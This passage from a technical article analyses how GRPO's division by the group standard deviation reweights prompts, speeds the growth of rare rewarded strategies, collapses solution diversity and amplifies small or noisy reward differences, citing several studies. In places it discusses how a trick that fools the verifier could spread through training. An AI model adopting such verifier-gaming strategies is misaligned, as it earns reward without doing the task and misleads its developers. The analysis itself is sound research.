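$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight rollouts contain no successes, so every advantage in them is zero. The share falls to 44% with sixteen rollouts and 4% with sixty-four. At a success rate of 1%, 85% of groups of sixteen contain no successes.

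Bay and Yearick estimated how common silent groups would be on Big-Math, a set of mathematics problems. For 215,608 of these problems, the dataset records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved them in 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick treated these solve rates as the policy's success rates and calculated that 44% of groups would be silent at G = 8, 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula is a good approximation here.

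The model solved 4.0% of the problems in none of its 64 attempts and 7.2% in all of them. Bay and Yearick overstate the result when they treat this combined 11.2% as silent at any group size, because 64 attempts are too few to measure very low success rates. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% would go unsolved in 64 attempts about 73% of the time, but continued sampling would eventually produce a success. Rates this low matter especially for rare strategies.

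Silent groups become more common as the policy learns to solve its prompts. *DAPO* (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, 2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of prompts the policy solved every time kept rising during training. Fewer prompts in each batch therefore contributed to the update, which became noisier. Its remedy, dynamic sampling, discards silent groups and draws more prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation.

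Dynamic sampling was the last of several changes added one at a time to GRPO in training a 32-billion-parameter model. It raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the changes. The size of the gain may depend on the order in which the changes were added.

The extra sampling requires more computation. The DAPO team argues that it need not slow training much, because in many systems the longest answers determine how long generation takes, and their run reached the same score in fewer steps. Kim and colleagues counted rollouts instead. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 128 rollouts per prompt, DAPO needed 42.0 million rollouts to reach an average accuracy of 44.0%, while GRPO needed 16.0 million. Across eight combinations of model and group size, DAPO missed the target accuracy in two and used more rollouts than GRPO in the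 other six.

Dynamic sampling doesn't increase the weight of hard prompts relative to medium ones either. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that DAPO replaces a silent group with a different prompt and doesn't sample the same prompt again, so most attempts at very hard prompts are still discarded. It says this biases training towards medium difficulty. However, the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to an ordinary GRPO update. Removing them and refilling the batch from the same pool scales up every prompt's expected contribution by the same factor, so the balance between hard and medium prompts doesn't change. Changing it would require more rollouts on the hard prompts, which is Reinforce-Ada's approach.

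### How finite groups weaken the reweighting

The difficulty weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ has no upper limit as p approaches 0, but it assumes a very large group. For a group of any size, the prompt's update is $\sigma(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$, so its expected value is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma](\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where silent groups count as σ = 0. Dividing by the gradient of p gives the difficulty weight for groups of size G:

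$$w_G(p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{p(1-p)}.$$

If the small constant in the denominator is zero, this is also the derivative of the exact finite-group objective in Davis and Recht. As the constant grows, the objective moves from the arcsine towards p. The formula gives the following weights.

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | Large-group limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.86 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
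| 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.27 | 4.34 | 4.59 |
| 0.01 | 2.61 | 3.73 | 6.74 | 10.05 |
| approaching 0 | 2.65 | 3.87 | 7.94 | no limit |

With eight rollouts, a gain at p = 0.05 is weighted only 1.3 times as much as a gain at p = 0.5, compared with 2.3 times in the limit of large groups. The bottom row equals $\sqrt{G-1}$, the advantage of a lone success. When successes are very rare, almost every mixed group has exactly one success, so the weight can't exceed that rollout's advantage. Doubling the group size raises this maximum by a factor of about 1.4.

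Bay and Yearick express the same effect as the fraction of the large-group update that a finite group produces on average. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, eight rollouts produce 93% of that update and eleven produce 95%. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, eight rollouts produce 54%, and reaching 95% would take 69.

Training on the centred advantage has no such dependence on difficulty. Its expected multiplier is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)$, so the difficulty weight is $(G-1)/G$ for every prompt. This holds even though some groups are silent. Hard prompts produce fewer mixed groups, but those groups have larger updates relative to the true gradient, and the two effects cancel exactly.

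### How large the shift is on real problems

The effect of the division on a whole training set depends on how many of its prompts are very hard or very easy. Bay and Yearick added up the prompt multipliers over the Big-Math problems and calculated the share belonging to problems with solve rates below 10% or above 90%. In the large-group limit, this share is 13.9% without the division and 24.7% with it. The share for problems with solve rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

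At G = 8, the shift is much smaller. In a simulation with initial success rates drawn from the same data, the extreme prompts' share was 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it. The division increased their share by about a fifth, compared with more than three quarters in the limit of large groups. With groups of 64, the difficulty bias would be close to its full size for most prompts, though not for those with success rates near 1%.

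These shares are based only on the multipliers. In a language model, the length of $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$ also varies from prompt to prompt, so the parameter changes could be more or less concentrated on extreme prompts than these shares are.

Over 150 training steps in the simulation, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. A version that kept resampling groups whose rewards were all the same improved fastest but needed 3.5 times as many rollouts.

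The simulation gave each of the 6,000 prompts its own policy instead of training one language model on all of them. Each policy had a single adjustable parameter, which set only the probability of success. Progress on one prompt could not help or harm another, so the simulation leaves out the competition between prompts that makes the choice of objective matter. It also leaves out reward hacks, because every success is genuine. Part of the gap may also reflect faster training overall. The standard deviation of 0-or-1 rewards never exceeds 0.5, so the division at least doubles every update, and a fair comparison would need a higher learning rate for the version without it. Still, the result illustrates that extra weight on hard prompts can raise their solve rates within a limited number of steps.

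### A separate bias in mixed groups

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, describe a problem that arises even without the division. They compare the centred advantage with the value it would have if the trainer knew the success rate exactly, which is the reward minus p. The error is p minus the group's mean reward, and it averages zero over all groups. But only mixed groups lead to updates, and on a hard prompt those are the groups in which the policy did better than usual. Their expected mean reward is

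$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{k}{G}\,\middle|\,\text{mixed}\right] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}.$$

For p = 0.05 and G = 8, the expected success rate in a mixed group is 0.149, about three times the true rate. The centred advantages in mixed groups are therefore too low by 0.099 on average. By the theorem, this error is negative when p is below one half, zero at one half, and positive above it. At p = 0.95, the advantages are too high by 0.099 on average.

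For very hard prompts, the error occurs in every mixed group. A mixed group of eight has a mean reward of at least 1/8, so if p is lower than that, every advantage in the group is too low. Larger groups greatly reduce the error when p is not too extreme. At p = 0.05, the average error drops to 0.039 with sixteen rollouts and 0.002 with sixty-four. The bias that Liu and colleagues describe instead grows with group size and reaches full strength only in large groups.

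Yang, Chen and colleagues also find that a success on a hard prompt gets too little credit on average, and a failure on an easy prompt gets too small a penalty. They infer that the policy learns too little from hard questions and exploits easy ones too much. They propose adjusting advantages according to a running estimate of difficulty, which improved GRPO's results on five mathematics benchmarks.

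The theorem about the advantages is correct, but the inference about learning does not follow from it. For a success on a hard prompt, the shortfall is almost entirely the factor $(G-1)/G$ that separates the centred advantage from the leave-one-out advantage, and a slightly higher learning rate cancels it. Failures are distorted more. At p = 0.05 and G = 8, a failure in a mixed group gets −0.145 on average instead of −0.05. This strengthens the contrast between successes and failures, and the average update from such a group is about 2.6 times the true gradient of the success rate. The silent groups contribute nothing, so the average over all groups is 7/8 of the true gradient, the same as for every other prompt. The benchmark gains may be evidence that extra weight on hard prompts is useful, but they don't establish that centring had given those prompts too little.

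The bias remains after the division. Yang, Chen and colleagues prove that when p is below 1/G, a success in a mixed group still gets a smaller normalized advantage on average than it would if the trainer knew p. When p is above $(G-1)/G$, it gets a larger one. This happens because the trainer computes the standard deviation from the same unrepresentative group as the mean. With eight rollouts, a mixed group's standard deviation is at least 0.33, while the true value at p = 0.05 is 0.22, so dividing by the group's value enlarges the advantage too little.

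In that example, a success gets 2.35 on average, compared with 4.36 if p were known. The difficulty weight falls by the same 46%, from 4.59 to 2.47. GRPO with groups of eight therefore gives this hard prompt about half the weight it would have under the arcsine objective. That is still more than it gives an evenly split prompt, whereas the plain success-rate objective would weight the two equally.

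## How fast a rare rewarded strategy grows

GRPO gives a lone success a large weight, but how fast the strategy behind it grows also depends on how often a group contains such a success. The gradient of expected reward is the natural standard for how much growth a strategy's reward justifies, and any growth beyond that is excess. Training on the centred advantage follows this gradient on average, so each strategy gains in proportion to what it adds to the success rate.

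The comparison also depends on the learning rates. The division at least doubles every update, so at equal learning rates almost any strategy would seem to grow too fast. The figures below therefore use learning rates that give a prompt with p = 0.5 the same expected update with and without the division. This matching point is a convention. A developer who tunes the learning rate on a training set full of hard prompts would probably choose a lower one with the division, and the excess would be smaller. The standard also assumes that the verifier's reward is correct, so a strategy that cheats can grow at exactly the justified rate.

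### The expected update

Take a prompt on which only one strategy succeeds, and let p be the probability that a rollout uses it. If p is far below 1/G, nearly all groups are silent and nearly all mixed groups contain exactly one success. Such a group turns up with probability of about $Gp$. Its prompt multiplier is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$ with the division and $(G-1)/G^2$ without it, so the expected multipliers are

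$$\text{with the division: } p\sqrt{G-1}, \qquad \text{without it: } p\,\frac{G-1}{G}.$$

Their ratio is $G/\sqrt{G-1}$. Dividing this by the same ratio on an evenly split prompt, which is already about 2, gives the excess.

| Group size G | Division's effect on the rare strategy | Division's effect at p = 0.5 | Excess after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
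| 64 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The excess is about $\sqrt{G}/2$ for groups of size G, regardless of the strategy's probability p. In groups of sixteen, a strategy that the policy uses once in a thousand rollouts and one it uses once in a million both grow about twice as fast as justified. Under the arcsine objective, which assumes infinitely large groups, the excess would be about $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, or 16 for the first strategy and 500 for the second. Group size therefore limits the excess to a modest factor in ordinary training.

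### From one in a thousand to one in sixteen

How long the growth takes depends on the policy. The simplest case is the one-parameter policy that Bay and Yearick used in their simulation, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and θ is the log-odds of success. An update changes θ by the learning rate η times the prompt multiplier, and a small change in θ changes p by $p(1-p)$ times as much. For small p, the expected growth per update is therefore

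$$\Delta p \approx \eta\sqrt{G-1}\;p^2 \ \text{ with the division}, \qquad \Delta p \approx \eta\,\frac{G-1}{G}\;p^2 \ \text{ without it.}$$

One factor of p is the chance of sampling a success. The other arises because θ is the log-odds, and a fixed rise in θ increases a small p in proportion to p.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives an equation of the same form and compares GRPO to natural selection. The comparison is loose for rare strategies, because a rare type with a fixed fitness advantage grows by a constant percentage per generation, while a rare strategy's percentage growth under GRPO starts close to zero and rises with p.

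The table gives the time for p to grow from 0.001 to 1/16, where a group of sixteen contains one success on average. With the division, η is 0.1, which would raise the success rate on an evenly split prompt from 50% to about 51.2% in one update. These numbers come from a calculation using expected updates, without clipping or a KL penalty, rather than from a training run.

| Training rule | Updates needed |
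|---|---|
| Division, G = 16 | 2,600 |
| No division, learning rate matched | 5,130 |
| No division, same η | 10,590 |
| Division, infinitely large groups, learning rate matched | 580 |

At G = 16, dividing by the standard deviation halves the time a rare rewarded strategy takes to grow. In the limit of infinite group size, it would cut the time to about a ninth. Without the division, the matched time does not depend on group size.

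At the start, only about one group in 63 contains a success, and the other 98.4% provide no learning signal. Each lone success multiplies the odds of another by only 1.024. It takes half of the 2,600 updates for p to double to 0.2%, while the last doubling, from 3.1% to 6.25%, takes about 50. The success rate stays near zero for most of the run and then rises rapidly, with or without dividing by the standard deviation.

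*Predictable GRPO* (2026) models the success rate during its final approach to a stable value, and treats the spread of the advantages as a constant that doesn't depend on the group size G. In this model, group size affects only the noise in the success rate, not its average course, which seems to contradict the dependence on group size. But a rare strategy starts far from the stable value, in the region where the cap matters.

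### Adaptive optimizers and shared parameters

The calculation assumes plain gradient ascent, but most developers use Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. The effect depends on which other prompts use the same parameters. If a parameter received gradients only from this one prompt, Adam would cancel the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because a gradient four times as large would be divided by a running average four times as large. The rare strategy would then grow equally fast with and without the normalization, and faster than plain gradient ascent suggests. If thousands of prompts share the parameter, Adam scales all their gradients for it by about the same factor, as a change in learning rate would, and the excess of about $\sqrt{G}/2$ remains. The second case is probably more realistic because language models share most of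 their parameters across prompts, but the factor of 2 at G = 16 is an estimate for an idealized policy.

Sharing parameters matters even more for the absolute speed. If the strategy works on only one prompt and shares nothing with others, the policy needs 2,600 visits to that prompt, and real runs visit a prompt far fewer times. If one parameter controls the strategy on every prompt in the batch, each training step supplies a full expected update, so the policy needs 2,600 steps. R1-Zero ran for 10,400. A strategy this rare can therefore take over within a run only if it transfers across prompts, as a general problem-solving habit or way of fooling a verifier might.

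The same sharing can also hold a strategy back, because updates from other prompts may make it less likely.

### Success amplification

Mroueh analyzes what success rate repeated GRPO training would reach if each round were optimized perfectly. His analysis leaves out clipping, uses the exact success rate instead of a finite group's, and lets the policy take any form. In each round, the previous policy's success rate determines the advantages, and the new policy is the one that maximizes the reward term minus the KL penalty for diverging from the reference model.

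That best policy multiplies the reference probability of every success by one common factor and that of every failure by a smaller one. In terms of log-odds, Mroueh's recursion becomes

$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\delta}},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate, β is the strength of the penalty and δ is the small constant in the denominator of the advantage. The last term is always positive. Any success rate that reproduces itself from one round to the next, called a fixed point, must therefore be higher than $p_{\text{ref}}$. This is what Mroueh means by success amplification. If the reference model never succeeds, the success rate stays at zero.

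The penalty stops the gains from compounding. Each round's shift is measured from the reference model, and the previous policy matters only through its success rate. This can make a rare success unstable. With $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.001$ and a strong penalty of β = 5, the first round raises the success rate to about 35%. The difficulty weight is much smaller at 35%, so the second round lowers the rate to 0.15%. The recursion has a fixed point near 0.9%, but Mroueh reports that it fails to converge for these values.

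The swings occur because the weight on rare successes has no upper limit when the group is infinitely large. If the same recursion used the average weights from groups of sixteen, the shift would be at most 3.87/β and the success rate would settle near 0.2%. Without division by the standard deviation, the shift is 1/β at any success rate, so the recursion reaches its fixed point in the first round.

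At the penalty strengths that developers use, the recursion is of little use for predicting speed. In Mroueh's own experiment β was 0.1, so the shift in log-odds is at least about 20, enough to raise even a one-in-a-thousand success rate to near certainty in one perfect round. He trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model for one pass through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with groups of sixteen. The average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate rose quickly to 100% on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly moved on questions the model had never solved. These patterns resemble the recursion, but the questions were not in the training set, and the average stayed far below what perfect rounds would produce. The number of gradient steps limited growth much more than the penalty did.

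### A rare success and a rare method

So far the rare strategy has been the only way to earn the reward. Now suppose the policy usually solves a prompt by a common method and occasionally by another. All successes in a group get the same advantage, so in a group with thirteen successes each gets 0.48, whichever method it used. Dividing by the standard deviation gives successes more weight when they are rare in the group, but it gives no extra weight to a success for using a rare method, because the division depends only on the success count.

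A rarely used trick that always satisfies the verifier gets the advantage of 3.87 on prompts where honest attempts all fail, because it is then a rare success. Where honest attempts mostly succeed, the trick is still a rare method, but it gets the same advantage as any other success.

On the second kind of prompt, the rare method can even shrink although the verifier rewards it every time. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* proves that in an idealized policy with a separate score, or logit, for each possible answer, a GRPO update leaves the logits of unsampled answers unchanged. Probabilities have to sum to one, however, so an answer with an unchanged logit loses probability when likelier answers gain. If a mixed group contains only the common method and failures, the rare method's log-probability changes by

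$$-\eta\,\sigma\,(a - f),$$

where a is the probability of the common method and f that of failure, treated as a single outcome. The rare method loses whenever the common method is likelier than failure.

Suppose the common method has a probability of 79%, the rare one 1%, and failure 20%. Averaged over all groups of sixteen, including those that sample it, the rare method loses about 2.1% of its probability per update at η = 0.1. Without dividing by the standard deviation, and with a matched learning rate, it loses 1.8%. The loss comes from ordinary policy gradient in a policy where raising one method's probability lowers the others', and the division speeds it up slightly on this prompt. Mroueh's perfect rounds would avoid the loss, because they keep the successes in the same proportions as in the reference model.

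Reinforcing sampled successes less seems to preserve alternatives. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* describes an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and groups of eight responses. After ordinary GRPO, the model did worse than the original on two of three benchmarks when given 256 attempts per problem. With the advantages of successes cut to a tenth, it matched the original at 256 attempts and beat it on the hardest benchmark. The change also made the policy steadily more random, which sometimes destabilized training later on.

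### Unlikely proofs in theorem proving

The theorem-proving experiments of He and colleagues are the best-known evidence that GRPO favours solutions that were already likely. They trained an existing prover model for one pass over 9,600 theorems and mainly measured pass@N, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds. On 200 held-out theorems, GRPO clearly improved pass@N for N from 1 to 16, but at large N, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original.

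He et al. attribute the decline to GRPO's tendency to raise the probability of likely proofs but rarely that of unlikely ones, which they call rank bias. They measured it on the correct proofs sampled for the first 800 training problems, ranking each proof within its group by its original probability. They also found it in a toy problem with 128 possible actions and a small neural network.

These results are consistent with the growth calculation. Most correct proofs in such a sample come from theorems that the model often proves, so an unlikely proof there is usually a rare method among several, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it no extra weight. The ranking also has a weakness, which is that long proofs tend to rank low even if they use a common idea, because they contain more tokens.

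He and colleagues suspect that the optimizer contributes to rank bias, and shared parameters may contribute too. A typical proof resembles many other rewarded rollouts, so updates on those rollouts also reinforce it, while an unusual proof benefits mainly from its own updates. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) supports this explanation. It finds that updates favour the correct answers that were initially more likely over other correct answers, and that models apply strategies from problems they solve easily to other problems.

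Two changes helped. The first, which He and colleagues call an unlikeliness reward, reduces the reward of a correct proof by up to a quarter the more likely it is relative to the rest of its group. The second makes two or three updates on each batch instead of one. Likely proofs then reach the clipping limit early, and the later updates act mainly on the unlikely ones. The number of training theorems with at least one correct proof in 32 attempts rose as follows:

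- 7,707 for the original model without training
- 7,860 with ordinary GRPO
- 8,008 with two updates per batch
- 8,023 with the unlikeliness reward
- 8,065 with both

The improved versions also used a KL penalty five times as strong. A control run with only the stronger penalty stopped the decline at large N but improved little on the original model, so the penalty alone doesn't account for the gains. None of these runs removed the division, so the experiment doesn't show whether rank bias would be weaker or stronger without it.

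### Groups that miss the rare method

A group can also update the policy without containing the rare method at all. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. If a prompt's success rate is p and the rare method's probability is τ, the probability that a group is mixed but contains no rollout using the rare method is

$$(1-\tau)^G - (p-\tau)^G - (1-p)^G.$$

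The first term is the probability of missing the rare method, and the other two subtract the silent groups. For the prompt above, with p = 0.8 and τ = 0.01, the probability of updating the policy without the rare method is 32% at G = 2, 77% at G = 8 and 83% at G = 16, then falls to 53% at G = 64 and 8% at G = 256. Medium-sized groups are the most likely to do this because very small groups are often silent and very large ones usually include the rare method.

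Plyusov and colleagues first tested the consequences in a simulated policy with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct answers rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of them, and most of the other correct answers became less likely.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems with five group sizes. Before this training, the model averaged 10.9 on pass@1 and 70.5 on pass@256 over six mathematics benchmarks.

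| Group size | pass@1 | pass@256 | Loss of likelihood on rare correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

The last column shows how much training reduced the probability of a fixed set of correct answers that the original model had rarely produced. This measure and pass@256 are both worst at G = 8, which roughly fits the formula, although Plyusov and colleagues say their theory can't predict which group size should be worst. They suggest that groups of two preserve rare answers because so many of them give no learning signal. That can't be the whole explanation, since the run with groups of two still more than tripled pass@1.

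The sweep over group size G also suggests that dividing by the standard deviation was not the main cause of the lost alternatives. In groups of two, every mixed group has one success and one failure, so the division scales all updates equally and leaves their relative weights unchanged. Its reweighting then grows with every increase in G. If this were the main cause, groups of 32 should have done worst, but they recovered most of the loss.

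The remedy in *F-GRPO* multiplies all advantages in a group by $(1-k/G)^\gamma$, with γ usually 0.5. This shrinks the updates from prompts that the policy already solves often, where a common method crowds out a rare one. In a group of sixteen with γ = 0.5, a lone success keeps 97% of its advantage and a lone failure keeps 25%. The remedy cannot favour the rare method within a group, because every rollout gets the same factor.

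At G = 8, the change raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 and pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6. It also raised pass@256 for two related algorithms, DAPO and CISPO, and in two other models. But much of the gain may come from smaller updates. When Plyusov and colleagues kept ordinary GRPO and lowered the learning rate to match the average reduction, pass@256 reached 69.2, about five of the six points gained. In the same comparison, the unlikeliness reward of He and colleagues gave 69.1, and adding a KL penalty gave 72.0.

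Pass@256 can also fall when there are no alternative solutions to lose. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes, counting only one path per maze as correct, and performance with many attempts still dropped early in training. The policy must have become less likely to find the accepted path in some mazes while it improved on others. Their reweighting helped here too. Across group sizes from 4 to 128, final pass@256 ranged from 75.9 to 96.5 with reweighting and from 67.3 to 76.9 without it.

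The most direct evidence on dividing by the standard deviation comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), which counts the distinct ways a model solves a problem before and after training. It compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, and with a third method, MaxRL. A 3-billion-parameter model had fewer kinds of solution after training in 14 of 15 comparisons. The sharpest drop came with Dr. GRPO, where the number of held-out Python problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 before training to as few as 22 after.

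The model may still be able to use the lost methods. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studied Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and separated the opening choice of method from the steps that follow. Training shifted the probabilities of the opening choices 11 to 16 times as much as those of the later steps. The model could still carry out the lost methods but rarely started them. Interventions aimed at the opening choice restored up to 38% of the solution coverage without lowering single-attempt accuracy.

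## Small reward differences enlarged to full size

With pass/fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge an update by a factor of at most about 4.1 in groups of sixteen. Many training runs instead use graded rewards, such as a reward model's score, the share of unit tests passed, or a pass/fail result plus small bonuses for brevity or format. Graded rewards can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so the multiplier has almost no upper limit.

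### How the scale of a difference disappears

Suppose seven of eight rollouts score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.51. The mean is 0.50125 and the standard deviation is about 0.0033, so the best rollout gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Seven zeros and a one give the same advantages, because normalization cancels shifts and changes of scale in graded rewards just as it does in pass/fail ones. Scale matters only because of the small constant added to the denominator. A constant of 0.0001 lowers the advantage of 2.65 by about 3%, and it would halve the advantage only if the gap between the scores shrank from 0.01 to 0.0003.

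Enlarging small reward differences departs more clearly from what the reward justifies than the pass/fail case does. A lead of 0.01 contributes a hundredth as much to expected reward as a lead of 1, and training on the centred advantage gives it a hundredth of the weight. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both leads the same weight, so the group with the smaller lead counts 100 times too much relative to the other. With pass/fail rewards in groups of sixteen, the division changed relative weights by a factor of at most 2.07.

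With pass/fail rewards, the success rate determines the standard deviation, so dividing the gradient by the standard deviation amounts to optimizing a different objective, which in large groups is the arcsine function. With three or more reward levels, two policies can have the same average reward but different standard deviations. The divided gradient is then generally not the gradient of any function of the policy, so no alternative objective explains the weights.

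On a single prompt, the expected update still favours higher reward. Enlarging a tiny reward difference becomes a problem when that difference competes with something more important, either on other prompts in the batch or in the task itself.

### Noisy scores and illusory advantages

Reward models are noisy, and dividing by the standard deviation can turn that noise into large advantages. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write each reward as $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the answer's true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of a group's rewards is then about $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$. The division rescales this variance to 1 in every group, regardless of how much of it was noise.

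A reward model's noise might have a standard deviation of 0.1, while the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and only 0.01 on another. Noise would then make up 99% of the reward variance in the second prompt's group. Dividing by each group's standard deviation raises that group's share of the two groups' total squared advantages from about 1% to half. The division gives the nearly uninformative group as much influence as the informative one, although it leaves the signal-to-noise ratio within each group unchanged.

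Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, on 10,000 user prompts, with a reward model grading eight rollouts per prompt. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative-writing prompts from a second benchmark. It also made the model's answers slightly more varied. When the researchers added a reward for diversity, removing the division again improved most measures but lowered the creative-writing score by 0.9 points.

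Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference on mathematics problems with an exact 0-or-1 check. The paper argues that the division helps when rewards are reliable and harms when they are noisy and tightly clustered. Its experiments support the claim about harm, but they showed no benefit when rewards were reliable.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found a similar problem in training image generators. Reward models give nearly identical scores to similar images made from one prompt, and dividing by the tiny spread in scores enlarges the differences into what the researchers call an illusory advantage. They blame this effect for runs in which scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark.

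They also state that the gradient's size is proportional to $1/\sigma$, which overstates the effect. The centred rewards shrink along with $\sigma$, so the advantages stay the same size as the scores move closer together. The update doesn't shrink as it should, but it doesn't grow without limit either.

As a remedy, Wang, Li and colleagues compare the images in a group pair by pair and use each image's share of wins as its reward. This doesn't restore the lost scale, because a strict ranking of eight images always gives win rates from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.33, however much or little the images differ. Any benefit would have to come from better judgements about which image is best. They partly argue this themselves, saying that comparing similar images is more reliable than scoring them one at a time. Because their method changes the reward model as well as the spread of rewards,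 its success isn't direct evidence that dividing by the standard deviation caused the bad images.

### A small bonus that took over training

More direct evidence comes from Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, who added a small bonus to a pass/fail task and then removed only the division. The task was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores in which an agent has up to fifty steps to reach a goal. Success earned 10 points and failure 0. Before each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A fixed rule scored the prediction between 0 and 1, and the agent received

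$$\lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1,$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the prediction score at step t. Over an episode these payments add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, because the intermediate terms cancel. The total bonus can therefore never exceed 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

That bound gives no protection in a group where every rollout fails. With pass/fail rewards alone, such a group is silent. The bonus makes the rewards differ slightly, and the division enlarges the difference. Write the total reward of rollout i as $R_i = C + \lambda s_i - p_i$, where C is the task reward that all the failures share, $s_i$ is the bonus before multiplication by λ, and $p_i$ is a small penalty for invalid actions. The advantage is

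$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar{s}) - (p_i - \bar{p})}{\mathrm{std}(\lambda s - p) + \epsilon} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\mathrm{std}(s)}$$

when the bonus varies much more than the penalty and the constant $\epsilon$ is negligible. The coefficient λ cancels. A developer who considers the bonus too strong and cuts it to a tenth leaves the update in these groups unchanged.

Wang tested this with λ set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in all-fail groups were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and all three policies ended with a success rate of 1% or less. However, each invalid action also incurred a penalty of 0.1, which could have dominated the reward spread at the smallest λ. In that case, the advantages would not depend on λ either. Wang blames the bonus because runs with the penalty but no bonus never collapsed, and because the collapsed policies had become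 perfect at predicting.

A 4-billion-parameter model's success rate reached 34% by step 25, then declined gradually from around step 45 to zero by step 85. By that point, the model predicted every observation correctly and used all fifty steps without completing the task. Wang describes a feedback loop in which all-fail groups reward predictability, the policy moves towards familiar situations, and the resulting failures produce more all-fail groups. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprises would not simply sit in a dark room.

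For the ablation, Wang changed the advantage formula and kept the bonus. The first column of results averages the last six checks during training, and the second gives the finished model's success rate over 140 games.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | End of training | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, with the division (baseline) | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Bonus, with the division | 1.0% | 0.7% |
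| Bonus, without the division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No bonus, without the division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Bonus, with the division, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |

Success fell to practically zero when the bonus was combined with division by the standard deviation. Without the division, the model did about as well with the bonus as with no bonus at all. Dropping the all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, which supports the explanation that the damage starts in those groups.

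Wang also ran a control that separates wasted updates from harmful ones, replacing the prediction bonus with random rewards of the same variance that the policy could not influence. Success dropped to 23.4%, less than half the baseline, but did not collapse. The enlarged noise slowed learning, while the enlarged bonus gave the policy something to optimize instead of the task.

Gradually reducing the bonus to zero came too late to prevent the decline, which began while the coefficient was still about 0.07. The policy did not recover during some thirty final steps of almost pure GRPO. A faster reduction, completed during the early period of improvement, left the policy at 40.1%.

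Unlike the GRPO described so far, this implementation pools every step of every rollout in a group, up to 4 × 50 = 200 values, and divides by their common standard deviation. The largest possible advantage among 200 values is about 14, compared with 1.5 among four, so advantages of 7 to 9 could not occur if the trainer compared only the four rollout totals. Pooling also explains why limiting the total bonus did not help. The division acted on the bonuses at individual steps, which kept fluctuating. λ cancels with or without pooling, but pooling may affect how severe the collapse is.

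The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher. Its experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters from one family, and most variants had only one run, so the small gaps between the healthy runs mean little. The collapse is much better supported, because it occurred in eleven runs. Some of these were in a shopping simulation, where success was 60.4% without the bonus, 1.0% with it, and 59.4% with the bonus but without the division.

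### Phantom advantages

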